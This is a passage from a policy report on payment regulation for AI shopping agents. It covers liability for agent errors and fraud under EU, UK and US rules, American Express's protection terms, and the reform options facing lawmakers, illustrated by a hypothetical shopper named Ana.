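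A shop can usually avoid a fraud chargeback by having the issuer authenticate the customer at checkout, which moves the loss to the issuer. This liability shift works badly when the payer is absent, since there is nobody to authenticate. If the shop or its payment service provider (PSP) claims an exemption or charges the card as a merchant-initiated transaction, the shop usually keeps the risk of fraud. If the issuer decides to skip the check, the issuer bears the risk. Under a related rule in Article 74(2) of PSD2, a shop or its PSP that fails to accept strong customer authentication (SCA) must compensate the payer's PSP.

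Shops will also find it harder to contest fraud claims. Under Visa's rules, a shop can do so by showing that the internet address, device and other details match the customer's earlier purchases. An agent often runs on rented servers with changing addresses, so its orders may match nothing in Ana's history. A signed mandate could serve as evidence instead, but by April 2026 no card network had published a rule accepting one as a defence, according to *Regulation and Compliance*. Of the 100 British online retailers in The Payments Association's survey, 41 said they were very confident in the liability arrangements for agent payments, and they did not agree on who would pay in a dispute.

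### American Express's purchase protection

American Express has gone furthest by promising to cover an agent's mistakes. In an interview with This Week in Fintech, its head of innovation named two conditions: the agent must be registered, and it must have shared the cardholder's intent. The terms that American Express has published contain more:

- The card must be a US credit card that American Express issued.
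- The agent must be registered and use the company's developer kit.
- American Express must have received the purchase intent, and the cardholder must have authenticated it.
- The purchase must deviate from that intent.
- The cardholder must first try to return the goods, where possible.

American Express's protection covers the full price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error. The company may refuse a claim if the customer's intent is subjective or impossible to verify, for example if they asked for the "best" product. It announced the protection in April 2026 as a future offering, with full terms to follow.

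Suppose Ana had an eligible card. The 95-euro order would be an easy claim, since 95 is clearly more than 80. A claim for the flour would be much harder, because flour is a grocery. A claim over the false coffee listing would probably fail too, unless she had asked for a particular coffee or price. The protection therefore adds most when the customer has given precise instructions, which is also when she has the best argument that the payment was unauthorised. It would still help American customers, whose position under the general law is weaker than Ana's.

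### The American rules

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and transfers from bank accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards.

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and she gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom she gave her card, code or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that the person may no longer use it. The official commentary applies this exclusion to a relative or colleague who spends more than the consumer allowed, so she bears the whole loss.

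If Ana were American and had paid by debit card, she would have to bear the 95-dollar order, provided the same rule covers AI agents. *Regulation and Compliance* says it does, but its table of cases describes an order beyond the mandate as an open question. Ana could argue that software isn't a person. She could also argue that a token only the agent can use may not be a means of access, because Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* quotes a definition limited to devices "that can be used by the consumer". Neither argument helps her much, because if the software is only her tool, she started the transfer herself and it was never unauthorised.

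She has a much better case when a thief uses a stolen key, because she did not give it to him. She bears at most 50 dollars of the loss if she reports the theft of a card or code within two business days of learning of it, and up to 500 dollars if she reports it later. If she leaves an unauthorised transfer on her statement unreported for more than 60 days, she can be liable for later transfers without a cap.

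Regulation Z protects customers more. It caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at 50 dollars and does not expressly exclude use by someone to whom she gave the card. Liability depends instead on whether that person had authority, including apparent authority of the kind in *Minskoff*. *Regulation and Compliance* gives the example of an agent told to buy a flight for under 500 dollars that buys one for 520, and finds no clear answer in the text on whether that purchase is authorised.

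PSD2 has no equivalent of Regulation E's exclusion. If Ana lends her card to somebody who overspends, her bank has to argue that she consented or was grossly negligent, and the negligence argument fails if the bank did not require SCA.

American banks have started to put the harsher result into their contracts. Albu (2026) reported in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that, in October 2026, Citi did not allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts, and Bank of America was restricting their access to deposits until it had settled who would be liable for payments authorised by AI. In November, Citi added a clause for customers who give an agent their login anyway. As quoted by Digital Royalty, the clause treats whatever the agent does as "authorized by You", even if the login later leaks to others. It doesn't apply to Citi's own agents.

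The part of the clause about leaks may not survive a legal challenge. A customer has not given their login to a thief who finds it on a provider's server, and the federal statute behind Regulation E forbids contracts that waive a consumer's rights. The rest of the clause mostly repeats what the regulation already says about people who receive a customer's login.

Digital Royalty also found no mention of outside AI agents in the terms of nine British banks and accounts. A bank in Ana's country could not copy the Citi clause, because PSD2 does not let PSPs contract out of its protections to a consumer's disadvantage. But Article 64 leaves the form of consent to the contract, so the bank could ask Ana to agree that any order her assistant signs counts as her consent. Her 80-euro ceiling would then protect her only if the bank had also agreed to it.

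## Choosing among the proposed rule changes

The law does not yet settle how far a payer may delegate, so banks can write their own clauses about what an assistant's signature means. The EU has agreed nearly all of its new payment rules, while Britain is still consulting on its own. Lawmakers have five broad options, which they can combine.

| Option | Closest actual proposal | Can the assistant pay while Ana sleeps? | Who bears the 45 euros of flour? |
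|---|---|---|---|
| Keep SCA for each payment outside the exemptions | The EU's Payment Services Regulation (PSR), for payments that the payer starts | Only under an exemption | Ana, unless she can return it |
| Let one SCA cover a limited series of payments | Article 85a of the PSR; a possible British right to lodge a mandate with a bank | Yes, within the limits | Ana, unless she can return it |
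| Require outcomes instead of methods | The British plan to revoke the SCA regulations | If her bank is willing | Depends on separate liability rules |
| Make the agent provider liable, or license it | None in full | No change | The provider, if the law treats the flour as its error |
| Leave it to scheme rules and technical standards | The work of the card networks, the FIDO Alliance and EMVCo | Only where the law already allows it | Ana, unless a network promises to cover her |

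### What the EU and Britain have decided so far

The European Parliament's economic affairs committee approved the PSR on 5 May 2026 by 50 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Letter from the chair of the European Parliament Committee* (2026), dated 30 April, concerns an early second-reading agreement, in which Parliament accepts the Council's version unchanged. According to Berryman, after the Council's vote in October the PSR still needed Parliament's vote, signature and publication in the EU's Official Journal. It was therefore not yet law at the start of November.

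The compromise text that the Council of the European Union circulated in April gives a more exact timetable than the 18 to 21 months that Radiocor reported. The regulation enters into force 20 days after publication, and most of its rules apply 21 months after that. The Council may have adjusted some of these periods before October. If publication fell on 15 January 2027, the April text would produce these dates:

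| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 February 2027 | The PSR enters into force, and its new rule on recurring bank transfers applies at once |
| 4 February 2028 | Deadline for the European Banking Authority (EBA) to submit draft standards on SCA and its exemptions |
| 4 November 2028 | Most other rules apply |
| 4 February 2030 | Deadline for the European Commission to report on the regulation's scope, including technical service providers |

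The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) ran from 14 July to 6 October. In question 15, the government asks how payment rules need to adapt to AI agents, and gives authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments as examples. It says the current regulations, from 2017, predate AI and may not fully accommodate agents, but it offers no draft rule for agents. It plans to make its changes through secondary legislation, which does not need a new Act of Parliament.

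### Keeping a check on every payment

The best reason to ask Ana each time is that she knows what she wants. If her banking app showed 95 euros, she could refuse, and nobody would later have to work out whether the order was within her mandate. Asking her each time also needs no new law. ChatGPT Wallet and Visa's European purchases already work with the cardholder present.

For Ana, however, it means up to thirteen prompts. That many could tempt her to hand over her banking codes, and she might still approve the flour.

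EU lawmakers have kept this option as their starting point. They say in the PSR's recitals that the SCA requirements should not change substantially from PSD2, and they have kept dynamic linking. The chapter on authentication does not mention software agents, and the recitals mention AI as a tool for detecting fraud. Issuers will therefore still have to decide whether an order from Ana's assistant counts as one she places.

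The agreed text may close one way to avoid SCA. Under Article 85(2), a payee-initiated payment avoids SCA only to the extent that it starts "without any interaction or involvement of the payer". In its answers on PSD2, the Commission uses a narrower test, which is whether the payer has to do something specific to trigger the payment. Suppose the supermarket charges Ana every Thursday for whatever is on a list that her assistant edits. Under PSD2, she can argue that the calendar triggers the payment. Under the PSR, her issuer could reply that the assistant is her tool, so its edits involve her. She could answer that the edits change what is ordered and not how the payment starts, but her position would be weaker than under PSD2.

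Lawmakers chose the stricter wording because firms had interpreted merchant-initiated transactions (MITs) differently and some had abused the category to avoid strong customer authentication (SCA). A customer who sets up an MIT mandate remotely, with a payment service provider involved, will have to pass SCA once. MITs will carry the same consumer protection as direct debits, except for the right to a refund without giving a reason.

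Article 87 of the PSR also requires the payer's PSP to have an outsourcing agreement with any technical service provider that supplies and verifies the SCA elements. Under the recitals, the PSP remains fully liable for a wallet operator's failures and can audit the operator's security. These rules make AP2's trusted agent provider model harder to use for SCA. A provider that shows Ana the mandate on its own screen and checks her fingerprint would need agreements with her card issuer and the issuers of all its other users' cards. That probably favours large wallets over small agent developers.

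The rules might not help even an issuer that wanted to look out for strange orders. Article 83 lists the data an issuer may process to detect fraud, including the amount, the payee, the device and the payer's typical behaviour. The list does not include the contents of the basket or the mandate, and an agent's behaviour is weak evidence of the payer's.

### Letting one approval cover a series

If one SCA could cover a limited series of payments, Ana would need to concentrate only once, in January, when she is more likely to read what she is approving. The limits would also cap her loss, at 900 euros if one firm keeps the count. The main objection is that a bad approval could affect every order until the mandate ends in April, for example if a fraudster tricked her into signing or the assistant drafted the ceiling too high.

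The EU has accepted this option for bank transfers. Article 85a of the PSR would work like this for Ana:

1. She agrees with the supermarket how often she will pay and how much. If the amounts can vary, the agreement has to say in what circumstances.
2. She instructs her bank to make transfers in line with that agreement, and passes SCA once.
3. The supermarket asks the bank for each payment.
4. The bank pays without any further action from her.

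This is close to her mandate, and it would apply nearly two years before most of the PSR. She could claim refunds on the same conditions as for an MIT. Lawmakers introduced the rule to put bank transfers on an equal footing with other means of payment, not to help AI agents, and it only partly fits her assistant.

Article 85a excludes transfers that require additional action from the payer, so it again matters what starts the payment. If the supermarket would send a default basket anyway, the assistant's changes are optional and the transfer seems to meet this condition. If the supermarket sends nothing until the assistant orders, a bank could argue that Ana has acted through her tool and that the transfer is excluded. Like an MIT, the arrangement also needs a separate agreement with each shop, so it wouldn't cover one-off purchases elsewhere. Ana's monthly limit would apply across both supermarkets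 only if her bank added the payments together.

The British proposal would require banks to let a licensed payment initiation service, the firm that starts the payments, lodge "a payment mandate for a series of payment transactions". The UK government is considering whether to limit this requirement to banks that offer current accounts, or to banks above a certain size. Banks could charge for this access, except when customers move money between their own accounts.

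If Ana lived in Britain and her agent provider worked with such a service, her bank would hold the limits and neither supermarket would have to request the money. The government has not said whether one mandate could name several shops. If so, her bank could keep a single total for both supermarkets, which today's variable recurring payments don't offer.

The PSR has no equivalent of Article 85a for card payments that an agent starts, but the EBA could propose one. Article 85(11) lets it base exemptions on the level of fraud risk, the amount, how often a payment recurs, the channel and whether the payer is a consumer. These exemptions can lift both SCA and dynamic linking. The EBA could propose an exemption for repeated card payments under a ceiling that the payer has authenticated, and the Commission could adopt it without amending the regulation. The EBA must also consider technological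 neutrality, so the exemption would probably have to cover all delegated payments, not only those by AI agents. Issuers could still decline to use it.

### Requiring outcomes instead of methods

Britain may change its authentication rules more radically. The government has committed to start revoking the SCA regulations so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can write rules based on outcomes. The government cites an earlier review that found the detailed standards had reduced fraud but made paying more cumbersome.

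The government has not said what the new rules would require. The FCA might, for example, set a maximum rate of unauthorised payments and let each bank choose how to stay below it. PSD2's exemption for low-risk payments already works partly this way. Under such a rule, Ana's bank could accept the passkey approval she gave in January, hold her limits itself and let the weekly orders through.

The current rules assume that a person can answer a prompt. Putting authentication rules in the FCA's handbook would suit a technology that changes quickly, because the FCA could revise its handbook more easily than ministers can revise legislation. In January 2026, the FCA also launched the Mills Review into the long-term effects of AI on retail financial services.

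The drawback is that a bank would not know in advance whether its method was good enough, so a cautious one might refuse agents altogether. Two customers with identical mandates could then get different answers from their banks. A fraud target also would not address the flour, since nobody defrauded Ana.

Revocation would also affect refunds. The 2017 regulations, like PSD2, protect even careless customers when a bank fails to apply SCA, so without the SCA duty the law will need another condition for when this protection applies. The government may keep important consumer rights in legislation and move other requirements to the FCA, so refund rights could stay in legislation while the authentication rules move to the FCA's handbook. The government would have to make sure that the two sets of rules still work together, or customers whose agents pay without SCA could lose this protection.

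The EU has moved only slightly towards outcome-based rules. Strong customer authentication normally requires elements from two different categories, but under the Payment Services Regulation a payment service provider may use two biometric elements if it can show its supervisor that they are independent. This makes authentication more flexible for payers who are present, but it does not help when the payer is unavailable to authenticate.

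### Making the agent provider liable

None of the options so far changes who pays when the assistant makes a mistake within its limits. There is a strong case for making the agent provider pay, because it chooses the model, writes the assistant's instructions and can correct a fault for all its users at once, while Ana and her issuer can do none of this.

Without a rule, who pays for errors depends on each company's contract. American Express has promised to cover some errors, while OpenAI and Citi leave them with the customer.

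The PSR already makes some technology companies pay. If a hosting provider, such as an online platform, loses its legal protection for leaving known illegal content online, it must compensate a PSP that has refunded victims of the resulting fraud. Technical service providers that fail to support SCA will be liable for direct financial damage, up to the amount of the payment. Neither rule covers mistakes such as an assistant misreading a recipe.

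Lawmakers could extend this model so that the issuer refunds Ana first and then recovers the money from the agent provider. That would work for the 95-euro order and the stolen key, where the issuer probably already owes her a refund. It would not help with the flour, because she probably authorised that payment and the issuer would have nothing to refund or recover. For errors of this kind, she would need a direct claim against the provider.

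The hard part is defining an error. Thirty kilos of flour for a private flat is clearly one, but luxury coffee may be a poor choice or just an expensive one. If providers had to pay for every disappointing purchase, they would probably reject instructions as vague as "groceries" or ask Ana to confirm each order. A narrower rule could cover only purchases that no reasonable shopper would have made on the same instructions. Providers could then still offer loosely worded mandates, but Ana would bear the cost of more of the doubtful purchases.

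### Licensing the agent provider

A licence would let a regulator examine the provider before it starts trading and supervise it afterwards. The British government proposes eight regulated activities for payments and electronic money, and supplying an agent is not one of them. But it asks, in question 25, whether the definition of a payment initiation service is still suitable. A wider definition could cover some agent providers without a new kind of licence.

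In the EU, licensing agent providers would give Ana a practical advantage. Under the PSR's recitals, PSPs will have to take part in out-of-court dispute resolution if a consumer chooses it. For a 45-euro dispute, that is more useful than the right to sue. The duty does not apply to an agent provider that isn't a PSP.

Regulators would learn little from licensing about how well a payment firm's model chooses purchases, because they typically examine the firm's capital, management and controls. Licensing costs would also burden small developers most. The EU could reconsider licensing when the Commission reports on the PSR's scope, but on the assumed dates that report is not due until 2030.

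### Leaving it to schemes and standards

Lawmakers could instead let the industry continue developing its own standards. The card networks, the FIDO Alliance and EMVCo are already working on common ways to identify agents and record mandates, and they can revise their rules faster than a parliament can. Their formats also work across borders, which matters when an agent in one country buys from a shop in another.

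The companies that write industry rules would otherwise bear the losses, and Ana has no vote on those rules. The rules also cannot override her issuer's duty to apply SCA or her legal right to a refund. A standard can make her ceiling readable to every firm involved, but lawmakers have to decide what happens when a firm ignores it.

The British government proposes a supervised version of this option for open-banking schemes, the arrangements under which banks and fintech firms offer recurring payments. The industry would run the schemes, and the FCA could set rules on governance, fair admission and resilience. The FCA could also require each scheme to have a central pricing model and could cap prices if necessary. The government does not propose to let the FCA force banks to join, though it asks for views on this.

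A similar rule on fair admission would help with the card networks' lists of approved agents. Consumers would gain less from the proposed dispute procedures, which cover disputes between a scheme and its participants. A customer whose agent overspent would still have to claim from her bank.

### Combining the options

For a mandate like Ana's, the best starting point is a single SCA for a limited series of payments, with her own bank or issuer holding the limits. The weekly order could then go through without her approving it each time, and the firm that has to refund an unauthorised payment could also stop it. Shared technical standards would let that firm read a mandate she signed elsewhere. The agent provider should be responsible for serious errors within the limits, because her bank cannot see them. Agents that shop without a list of named payees carry more risk, so it makes sense to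 keep SCA for each of their payments until there is better evidence.

The EU can complete only part of this soon. Article 85a covers some bank transfers, and the EBA could do something similar for cards in its new standards. Making agent providers liable would probably need another law. Britain can still change authentication, consent and liability together. The risk is that it changes the authentication rules, which the government has already promised to revoke, before it settles liability.

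Under Article 82 of the PSR, PSPs must report fraud figures at least once a year, including how many refunds they refused and why. The EBA will draft the standards for these reports. If it required PSPs to mark payments started by agents, regulators could compare fraud and refused refunds under standing mandates with those for purchases that a person approved at the time. They could then use this evidence, which nobody yet has on a large scale, to set limits on payments made while the payer is absent.
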